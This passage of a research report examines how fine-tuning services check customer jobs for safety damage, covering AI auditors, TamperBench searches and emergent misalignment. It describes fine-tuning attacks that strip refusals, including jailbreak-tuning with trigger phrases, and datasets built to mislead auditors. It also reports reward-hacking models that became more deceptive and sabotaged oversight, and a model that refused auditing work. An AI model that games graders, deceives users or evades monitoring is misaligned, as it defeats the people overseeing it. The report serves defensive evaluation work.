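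Microsoft does assess these dangers elsewhere. It says its public model leaderboards use a benchmark that includes cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a separate process for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Testing only the base model for dangerous capabilities is reasonable if customers' fine-tuning adds little to them, as Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss suggests. But fine-tuning can also remove refusals, and testing only the four categories would miss a model that answers questions about weapons or malware but still refuses other harmful requests. Adding such questions to the release check would close that gap with little extra work.

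### An AI auditor for each job

Research has found that data screening and standard safety tests miss some harmful fine-tuning jobs. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can catch more of them. The agent receives the training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model. It decides when to stop investigating, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The host picks a threshold and blocks any job that reaches it.

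The researchers trained eight harmful models and five harmless ones through OpenAI's service. They chose harmful jobs that get past existing defenses, so the results apply to hard cases. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, making 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the percentage of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

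| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard safety test | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Read the data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Use every tool | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The standard test consisted of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used. It worked much better when the agent could adapt it to what it had read in the data. A fixed release check can't be adapted this way, because it uses the same questions for every model.

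The headline result of 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate depends on a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it would have cut detection to 6.2%, from about 90 of the 160 audits to 10. The 100 audits also covered only five models, too few to predict how often the agent would flag real customers' varied fine-tuning jobs.

Repeating the audit made the result more reliable. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit a job and an eleventh review their work and investigate further. Using only the data and questions to both models, the eleven agents detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so eleven audits would add roughly a tenth to the cost of a job.

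A newer model would probably audit better than Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, but its safeguards could interfere. Egler and colleagues avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because it refused to engage with some of the material. They also concluded that attackers could still frequently evade their auditor, and they expected some attackers to design datasets that mislead it.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One harmless job taught a model Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and afterward the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. An alarm about such a job is false if the host wants to catch only bad intentions, but not if it wants to catch weakened safeguards.

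Other false alarms happen because fine-tuning worked as the customer intended. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that looks for bias planted in one of a model's tasks. In three runs on 48 clean models, it wrongly flagged one model in two of the runs and two in the other, or about 2% to 4%. The method flagged one model every time because that model had learned from its task to use the word "record" in nearly every answer, so repeating the test does not help a customer in that position.

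### Missed jobs and blocked customers

A hypothetical example shows what such rates would mean for a whole service. davevoutila put Microsoft's customers for two tunable models in the hundreds, so suppose a host has 500 customers who each run 20 innocent jobs a year. The host also receives 20 harmful jobs. Data screening catches half of the harmful jobs, and the release check catches 40% of those that reach it. Each wrongly blocks 1% of innocent jobs.

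| | Harmful jobs | Innocent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 10,000 |
| Stopped by data screening | 10 | 100 |
| Stopped by the release check | 4 | 99 |
| Deployed | 6 | 9,801 |

Six harmful models go into use. The host blocks 213 jobs, of which 14, or about one in 15, are harmful. Each check wrongly fails only 1% of innocent jobs, but innocent jobs are so common that they make up most of the jobs that fail. A host that closed accounts after a single failure would mostly punish innocent customers.

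In general, with detection rates d₁ and d₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂:

harmful jobs deployed = harmful jobs submitted × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

innocent jobs blocked = innocent jobs submitted × [1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

Providers must measure the second check's rates on jobs that have already passed the first. If both checks look for the same signs, a job that gets past one will probably get past the other. In the extreme case, the second check would miss all ten remaining harmful jobs, and they would go into use.

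Suppose the host also runs Egler and colleagues' auditor with every tool, and its detection and false-alarm rates carry over. At 1% false alarms, it would stop about three of the six remaining harmful models and block 98 more harmless jobs. The 9,807 audits would cost at least $9,800, and probably more, since the figure of $1 per audit was for an agent with fewer tools. Lowering the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would block 490 harmless jobs instead of 98 and catch, on average, only 0.2 more harmful ones.

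Among the 500 customers, those who work with violent or medical text would also get most of the false alarms, as Ayala's experience suggests. Human review would help, and 213 blocked jobs a year is only about four a week. But privacy may be the obstacle, because reviewers would need to read customers' training data, and Microsoft promises to run its evaluations in private workspaces.

### When the same job gets a different result

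In a thread called *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a model had failed the release check. The customer then retrained GPT-4.1 mini on an older dataset that had previously passed, using the same settings and random seed, and that model failed too. The training data consisted of requests to analyze data and plans for doing so. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to keep this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where several customers had reported errors in the check, so the cause was probably a temporary fault.

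Data screening can vary by base model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer reported that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 mini and other newer models. Stricter screening for more capable models would make sense, but it means a result for one base model may not hold for another. Although this is only an anecdote, it shows why a provider should record which version of a check it tested.

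The same check can give a model different results by chance. Suppose a check asks 100 questions in a category and fails any model that gives more than five bad answers. It would wrongly fail a model that answers badly 4% of the time in about one test in five, and wrongly pass a model that answers badly 7% of the time in nearly three tests in ten. Asking more questions would make both errors less common. Neither Microsoft's guide nor OpenAI's gives the number of questions or the thresholds, so customers can't estimate how often these errors occur.

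### Testing the checks before launch

Before launch, a provider can test its checks by preparing harmful and harmless datasets, submitting them as a customer would and counting the mistakes. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 per job, so 100 harmful jobs would cost $12,000 at that rate. Even if the checks caught all 100, the true miss rate for jobs of that kind could still be as high as about 3%. The provider would learn even less about kinds of harmful job that nobody had thought to include.

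Chance affects whether some jobs pass the checks, so these jobs are neither clearly inside the permitted range nor clearly outside it. If q(x) is the probability that job x passes every check, the expected harm from one attempt is q(x) × H(x). Suppose job A would produce a model with a harm score of 80 and passes 30% of the time, while job B would produce a model with a score of 40 and always passes. On a single attempt, A's expected harm is 24 and B's is 40. If a customer can make ten independent attempts, A's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and its expected harm rises to about 78.

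How much the checks help therefore depends on what happens after a failure. Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, and both companies tell customers which categories to fix. That is fair to honest customers, but it also makes a malicious customer's next attempt cheaper and better informed. A host can count failures across a customer's jobs and send repeated ones to a human reviewer. The provider should include this response in its test, since a check that looks weak on one attempt may be adequate if the third failure leads to a review.

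If the checks miss a harmful job, the customer still gets a usable model. In the example, the checks reduce the number of harmful models from 20 to six, but they don't make those six any less dangerous. The provider therefore also needs to test some harmful models with the checks switched off, to learn how much damage one missed model could do.

Filters on requests and answers may limit that damage, but they vary by customer. Some of Microsoft's customers are also exempt from human review, though automated review may continue and Microsoft can restrict their access if it finds serious abuse. An assessor should therefore test the missed models under the loosest filters and monitoring that the host allows any customer who can fine-tune.

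## Searching for the worst permitted job

To learn how much damage a missed job could do, an evaluator must choose which harmful job to run. Nobody can test every permitted job, so the evaluator runs some, measures the results and uses them to choose what to run next.

### The search procedure

The evaluator first chooses the harm measure H. A common choice is StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. When Hossain and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its average score was 0.85 with one StrongREJECT grader and 0.76 with another, so a safety threshold means little without a specified grader.

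The evaluator then chooses datasets. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite many studies in which the content of the data strongly affected an attack's success. A sensible starting collection has at least one dataset of each kind known to weaken safeguards: openly harmful examples, a few harmful examples among ordinary ones, examples that teach obedience, and examples that are harmless in themselves but selected for the damage they do to safeguards. The evaluator submits each dataset with the host's checks on, to see whether it passes, and trains on it with the checks off, to see how it would change the model.

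For each dataset, the evaluator trains models at widely spaced settings and scores them. The evaluator then runs the next round of jobs at settings close to those that gave the worst results. Software can automate this step by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and proposing settings that are likely to give worse results.

Finally, the evaluator repeats the worst jobs with new random seeds and new test questions, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 40 jobs all produce models that answer 50% of harmful requests, and the evaluator tests each model on 100 requests. Chance alone will typically push the highest of the 40 scores to about 61%. Small tests are much noisier. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that two runs of an identical configuration produced models that refused 20% and 40% of harmful requests, a difference of two answers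 on a ten-request test.

### Why testing the corners is not enough

An evaluator who tests only the most extreme permitted settings could wrongly conclude that a service is safe, because the strongest training doesn't necessarily do the most harm. For Llama 3.1, AWS Bedrock permits a learning rate of up to 0.1, which is 1,000 times the default. *Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on a defense called RepNoise, reports that rates above 8 × 10⁻⁴ ruined the quality of the model's text. Bedrock's maximum is 125 times that. The models and training methods may differ, but a job at 0.1 would probably produce gibberish. At the other extreme, one epoch at the minimum rate might barely change the model.

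The most effective settings often lie between the extremes. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate at which each model learned medical text fastest. For every model, the best rate was between the lowest and highest they tried, and the next rate down and the next rate up either took longer to reach the target or never reached it.

Harm can also rise suddenly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares three defenses on Llama-2-7B by training adapters on harmful examples at six learning rates. TAR and RepNoise are older, and BECON is the paper's own. The table shows the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

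| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 54.1 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| 10⁻³ | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, BECON looks almost perfect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise looks best, and at 10⁻⁴ all three models give harmful answers about half the time. Some of the pattern may be chance, since RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, it withstood three epochs with one seed but failed after one epoch with another.

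Such sensitivity has misled researchers before. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the seed, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

### Harmful models and broken models

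A search that maximizes only compliance can select a model that agrees to every request but can't usefully help with any of them. This happened when Hossain and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B and picked the most harmful result. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%. StrongREJECT did not reveal the problem because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and an incorrect answer can be both.

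The search therefore needs a measure of competence, U, as well as H. Hossain and colleagues took the MMLU-Pro score as U and used this rule:

maximize H(x), subject to U(x) ≥ 0.9 × U(base model)

Harm and general ability have to be measured separately, because changes in the two were only loosely related across 48 combinations of model and attack.

The 90% line is a judgment call. Hossain and colleagues found more harmful models when they lowered it to 80%. A very capable model that has lost a fifth of its score may still be more dangerous than a weak one that has lost nothing. MMLU-Pro is also a poor guide to some of the skills that matter most. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not track it at all. A provider worried about biological weapons should test biology skills directly in each of the worst models rather than infer them from general knowledge.

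A model's competence can also decline during a job, so the finished model isn't always the most dangerous. Zloczower and colleagues trained a defended version of Qwen3-8B on harmful examples and tested it at 21 checkpoints. At the highest learning rate, its harm score peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.24, while its general ability dropped from 0.46 to 0.26. A customer who can use saved checkpoints could take an earlier one, so the evaluator should score the saved checkpoints too.

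### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench as a common way to run such searches. Earlier studies had been hard to compare, as *Deep Ignorance* notes, because they used different models, data, batch sizes and settings. TamperBench's main experiments covered 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights.

Two of the nine attacks represent accidents. They train on text from books, updating either all the model's weights or only an adapter. The other seven are malicious, and six of those train on harmful examples. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score for each of these six across the models. The three "jailbreak-tuning" attacks add a recurring element, such as a trigger phrase, to every example, and the model learns to associate that element with compliance.

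| Attack | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with an excuse for answering | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples, adapter | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in French, all weights | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | 0.76 |

The last malicious attack alters the model's internal representation of a request and leaves the weights unchanged. Searching for its best settings would have taken too much compute, so Hossain and colleagues ran it with one fixed configuration. For each of the others, they ran 40 trials per model, with software choosing the settings. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the number of updates from 16 to 1,024, the adapter rank from 8 to 64, the learning-rate schedule and the format of the prompts. Every dataset had 1,350 examples.

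The software optimized only for harm, and the researchers discarded the damaged models afterward, so some of the 40 trials probably went to models that had to be thrown out. A search that also considered competence from the start might have found more harmful models for the same money.

The worst score for every model was above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Of the five published defenses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR did best and lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model was badly damaged even before it was attacked, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro against about 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves. No defense both withstood all the attacks and left the model useful.

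### TamperBench and a hosted service

TamperBench assumes an attacker who has the weights, so its range of jobs overlaps with a hosted service's but doesn't match it.

| | TamperBench | Hosted services |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Nova: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴; Llama 3.1 on Bedrock: 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 |
| Updates on 1,350 examples | up to 1,024 | Llama 3.1 on Bedrock: up to 13,500 |
| Dataset size | 1,350 examples | Google Cloud: up to 10 million |
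| Adapter size | rank 8 to 64, or all weights | Google Cloud: 1 to 16 |
| Harmful data | unscreened | screened by some hosts |
| Training method | supervised | supervised, preference, reinforcement |

The 13,500 updates follow from Bedrock's standard limits for Llama 3.1, which are 10 epochs and a fixed batch size of 1. TamperBench uses batches of 16, so each of its updates draws on more examples, and comparing the raw counts exaggerates the difference. TamperBench tests learning rates up to ten times Nova's maximum but only a hundredth of Llama 3.1's. Training at the untested higher rates would probably produce mostly broken models, but nobody can be sure without trying it.

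A more serious gap is that the search leaves out some training methods. *Token Buncher* (2025) notes that studies of harmful fine-tuning usually assume supervised training, and it cites preliminary experiments in which reinforcement training readily got around existing defenses. A provider that offers reinforcement fine-tuning therefore can't rely on a supervised search to find its worst permitted job. A search of reinforcement fine-tuning jobs has to vary the grader as well as the data.

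The small dataset also lowers the harm scores somewhat. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the highest harm scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

However, a host that screens data would probably reject most of TamperBench's harmful datasets. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, closer to what might get through, with at most 64 updates on data that was only 2% harmful. Under this attack, tuning the settings of a defense called Booster lowered the harm score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full adapter attack, every version of the defenses they tuned scored 0.82 or higher. A defense that is useless for downloadable weights may still be worth having on a service that limits training and screens data, as long as customers can't get around those limits by running jobs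 in sequence.

### What a finite search proves

Let S be the set of jobs the evaluator has tested. All of them are in the permitted range P, so

max of H(x) over S ≤ max of H(x) over P

The worst job found gives a lower bound on the worst permitted job. More testing can raise the bound, but no amount of testing turns it into an upper bound. (The inequality concerns true harm, and a lucky score on a short test can exceed it, which is another reason to retest the worst jobs.)

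A search is therefore more informative when it finds a violation than when it doesn't. If a provider has decided that no model may score above 50 and the search finds one that scores 80, the service has failed, and further searching can't change that. If the worst job found produces a model that scores 30, the service may be safe, or the evaluator may have missed a worse job.

A lower bound can be far below the true value. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested methods of making a model forget hazardous biology. One method cut the model's score on a biology test from 0.70 to 0.26. The best of five attacks that changed only the prompt raised the score to 0.28, which suggested that the knowledge was nearly gone. Attacks on the model's weights and internal activity raised it to 0.66.

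For the numeric settings, an evaluator could get an upper bound by assuming that H changes smoothly, so that no setting between two tested ones is much worse than both. The sudden jumps in the learning-rate table make that assumption risky. For datasets, there is no obvious way to say which ones lie between two others. There are also too many datasets to test them all, because a customer with a pool of 10,000 examples can choose 1,000 of them in about 10¹⁴¹⁰ ways.

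Random sampling allows a weaker claim. If an evaluator draws 320 jobs at random and none is dangerous, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of jobs drawn in the same way are dangerous. But many jobs could still be dangerous, and an attacker doesn't choose jobs at random.

Mathematical guarantees exist for narrower questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that one model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. The method could make H more reliable for a model that the evaluator has already trained, but it can't cover models that nobody has trained.

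Another possible route to an upper bound is to show that the base model lacks the dangerous knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that lacking the knowledge doesn't guarantee that restoring the behavior will take many updates. It reports that reparameterizing an unfiltered model's weights easily reproduces the resistance that *Deep Ignorance* found in its filtered models. If so, some of that resistance may have come from how the weights were parameterized rather than from missing knowledge.

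An evaluator can check whether further searching seems likely to find anything worse. Zloczower and colleagues repeat the standard advice for testing defenses against attacks, which is to double the number of attack steps and see whether success increases. An evaluator can do the same with the number of trials and datasets. This check isn't proof, as one of their own results shows. A defense called VAA kept the harm score of the model Zephyr below 0.07 through three epochs of harmful training, but they say they don't know whether it would hold for longer.

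Che and colleagues suggest borrowing the engineering principle that a building should withstand greater loads than it is expected to bear. For a hosted service, this would mean testing with the checks off, with higher caps, and with better data than customers are likely to have. If even those jobs produce tolerable models, the provider has some margin for jobs it didn't think of.

### The cost of a sweep

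An evaluator who prepares 20 datasets, tries 25 combinations of settings on each and runs each combination with three seeds would run 1,500 jobs for one base model. At $120 per job, the average that Egler and colleagues paid on OpenAI's service, the sweep would cost $180,000. A provider that uses its own computers pays less. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of updates on an open-weight model may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $20 per job, the sweep would cost $30,000.

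TamperBench's main experiments were smaller for each model, with 40 trials of each of eight searched attacks. That made 320 jobs per model and 6,720 for all 21 models. The size of the base model can affect the cost more than the number of jobs does. At Thinking Machines' prices, the same job costs about 80 times as much on Kimi K3.1 Pro as on gpt-oss-20b. Every fine-tuned model also has to answer the test questions, and testing for laboratory or hacking skills can take far more work than grading refusals.

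Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing takes too much compute, and that researchers don't yet know which attack configurations are necessary. Testing only some of them therefore carries some risk of omitting a necessary one.

**Staged searches.** The evaluator could first try all 20 datasets with five combinations of settings and one seed, which takes 100 jobs. They could then run the four worst datasets with all 25 combinations, for another 100 jobs, and rerun the five worst jobs with four new seeds each, for 20 more. The total is 220 jobs, or $26,400 at $120 each, about a seventh of the full cost.

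An early stage could discard a job that would have become harmful later. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that introduced TAR, shows five repeats of one attack that differed only in the order of the data. All five looked stable for 500 updates, and then the results became more variable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* shows a similar delay for RepNoise, whose share of harmful answers was 13% after 5 epochs, 16% after 20 and 43% after 50. A cap of 5 or 10 epochs would keep a single job from reaching that point, but several jobs in a row could reach it.

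Scoring checkpoints also saves money. Zloczower and colleagues got 21 measurements from each of their 84 training runs. However, a checkpoint from the middle of a long job differs from the result of a short one, because the learning rate usually follows a schedule set for the whole job. Some of their early checkpoints came from the warm-up, when the learning rate was still rising.

A provider can run most of the search on a small model and repeat only the worst jobs on the large one, but small models can mislead in either direction. In TamperBench, they looked safer mainly because their harmful answers were lower in quality. After malicious attacks, harmfulness scores averaged 0.76 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, although the two models refused at about the same rate. In a smaller search with harmful examples and adapters, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83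 for the 8B version.

Glarou and Jaggi found the opposite bias. Their strongest defense tripled the amount of medical text needed to restore the ability of a model with 113 million weights, but increased it 20-fold for a model with about a billion. A provider that tested only the small model would have badly underrated the defense. Small models are probably more useful for ranking datasets and settings than for estimating how much harm the large model could do, and even the ranking needs checking.

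**Reuse across similar models.** When a provider adds a new version of a model, it can start with the jobs that did the most damage to the last one. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 models and found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, so a few well-chosen attacks may predict much of the others' results. But all 65 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with hazardous biology removed, and patterns may not carry over to a different family. In TamperBench, Qwen3 models with further training after the base stage generally ended up less harmful under attack than the base models, while the reverse was true for Llama. The attack that did the most damage overall was the worst for only 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who reused that attack alone would have missed the worst result for the other seven.

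## What ordinary customer jobs do to a model

To learn how often customers damage a model by accident, an evaluator needs to know what customers train on. Searching for the worst job a host permits doesn't show how often accidents happen. Hosts have a record of every job, but they have published little more than a few round numbers, some success stories and advice on settings.

### What customers train models to do

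One of the few usage figures dates from April 2024, when OpenAI reported in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models in the roughly eight months since it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5. That is at least ten models per organization on average, and perhaps over a hundred, so customers probably train many versions of a model and put only a few into use. Microsoft's more recent figure, trillions of tokens, measures how much customers used their finished models, not how many fine-tuning jobs they ran.

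Hosts describe mundane uses. OpenAI mentioned writing code in a particular programming language, summarizing text in a set format and personalizing content. Google Cloud lists classification, summarization, chat in a particular persona, and extractive question answering, in which the answer must be a phrase copied from a given text. In one of its examples, a customer wants chats summarized with the speakers' names replaced by numbered labels. Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* teaches newcomers to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash to summarize articles.

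An ordinary fine-tuning job can reach many people. The hiring site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations to job seekers. The tuned model needed 80% fewer tokens in each prompt, and Indeed went from sending fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million.

Some of the best-known examples aren't typical customer jobs. For the legal company Harvey, OpenAI trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law and similar material, about 40 times as much as fits in Google's dataset file. OpenAI staff worked on the project, which a customer couldn't have ordered through the ordinary service.

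OpenAI advises customers to start with its default settings, then add one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the examples closely enough, or remove one or two if its answers become too similar. It describes fewer than 100 examples as relatively few. Hosts' published defaults range from 1 to 5 epochs. A typical job therefore probably uses hundreds or thousands of examples, near-default settings and a few epochs to teach a format or a narrow task, though nobody outside the hosts can check this.

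Outsiders can examine only the models that people have made public. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) chose which base models, adapter methods and datasets to test by counting how often each appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected 2,688 models from the same site, all derived from a few small base models, and kept those whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety. Both methods favor people who publish and document their work, and a company that tunes a model to sort its support tickets has little reason to do either.

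### Harmless data, trained five times

Researchers can also imitate an ordinary job with public data, as Fraser and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on data from Dolly and a similar dataset called Alpaca, without any safety-related questions. They ran each job five times at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and saved the model after each epoch. Then they gave each saved model 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test that covers 44 topics from terrorism to unqualified medical advice. An automatic grader judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

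Both models became much more compliant after training on either dataset, but the size of the change was partly due to chance. The compliance rates of 73% and 82% mentioned earlier came from two copies of the Llama model trained on Dolly. A release check that rejected models above 75% would have passed only one of them.

Chance affects both a model's training and its answers. Fraser and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, scores still varied with the training seed. At 0.7, a single model's score also varied over five tests, generally by more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote a xenophobic insult on another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a finding that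 this kind of randomness changes a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the data or training itself caused the damage. They had the Llama model write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those answers. Compliance ended up far lower than after training on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it even fell in the first epoch. Unfamiliar content or style in the answers seems to cause most of the damage. A provider therefore can't certify training settings as safe for ordinary jobs without also sampling the data customers use with them.

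The exact rates may be unreliable for two reasons. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to versions whose names lack the usual "Instruct" label, so it isn't clear how much refusal training the models had before fine-tuning. Small fine-tuned models can also write nonsense, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples in which incoherent answers led to unreliable safety judgments.

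### The same test on GPT-4o-mini

Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and got the opposite result. On average, the fine-tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model, though scores varied a lot between seeds.

This could mean that OpenAI's service protects models well, but the experiment can't show how. OpenAI did not disclose its training method. The log of one job shows about 42 minutes of training followed by 13 minutes of safety testing, but that testing can only block a model's release, not make the model refuse more often. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied some other safeguard during training or when the model answered. If the safeguard was a filter on answers, the model's weights may still have become less safe.

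Other differences make the comparison even harder. The service kept only the models from epochs 3, 4 and 5, so the effect of the first epoch is unknown. Fraser and colleagues compared seeds only on Alpaca, because a job cost $17.42 with Alpaca and $37.95 with Dolly. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions, and the researchers dropped ten of the 440 requests.

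The fine-tuned models complied less often than the original model, but when they did comply with requests for hate speech, some of their answers were more toxic than any of the original's, including a death threat. Counting only refusals would miss this and show an improvement.

### Damage outside the usual tests

Many safety tests are in English, but customers often train models on data in other languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and trained six small models on each version. They used three seeds, two training lengths and some extra settings, which gave them 357 models to test, including the six originals.

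After one epoch of training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training the same base model in languages other than English generally made it less compliant in English, so an English-only release check could have missed the problem. In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more when training and testing were in the same non-English language than when both were in English. Whether compliance rose or fell also depended on the model. It often doubled for Gemma-3-1B but fell for Qwen3-0.6B in every language except Chinese, perhaps because training had damaged such a small model.

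Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in safety and changes in general knowledge. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports a similar mismatch. When all the weights of a Llama 3 model with extra safety training were trained on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the success rate of attacks rose from zero to 59.6%, while two other skills the model had learned declined much less than its safety did. A customer who checks only whether the model still does its work would notice little change.

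The damage can also be confined to the customer's own field. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a model trained on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit risk. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by only 4 points. But it refused none of the prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, and 96% of its answers to them justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. This experiment is the closest one here to a plausible business use, and the usual general safety tests would have missed almost all of the problem.

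Specialist training can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A provider therefore can't predict how a job will affect safety just from knowing that it is medical.

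### Flawed answers and emergent misalignment

Customer data that is wrong but not openly harmful can still cause emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Rao and colleagues note that matched comparison datasets did not have this effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and reproduces the original experiment.

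Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer with three seeds, then tested them on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

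Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch when screening data.

The effect can be large in open-weight models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

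A few mistakes in a large dataset probably won't cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, though they tested only a few proportions. An internal warning sign appeared sooner. At 5% bad data, the models' answers still passed the test, but activity associated with toxic characters had increased. They think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones.

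The damage was easy to reverse in the tests. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of correct code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it instead on 120 correct health answers cut the rate to 0.5%. A customer who finds the problem may be able to fix it with little training data.

Reinforcement fine-tuning carries a related risk for honest customers, because a model can learn to exploit loopholes in the grader. Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on coding problems instead of solving them. The models gave no misaligned answers on the 44 prompts, but in other tests they were more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight.

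### Mistakes that people make

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad answers written by an AI model. The mistakes in customers' data are often made by people, and the evidence on how these mistakes affect a model is mixed.

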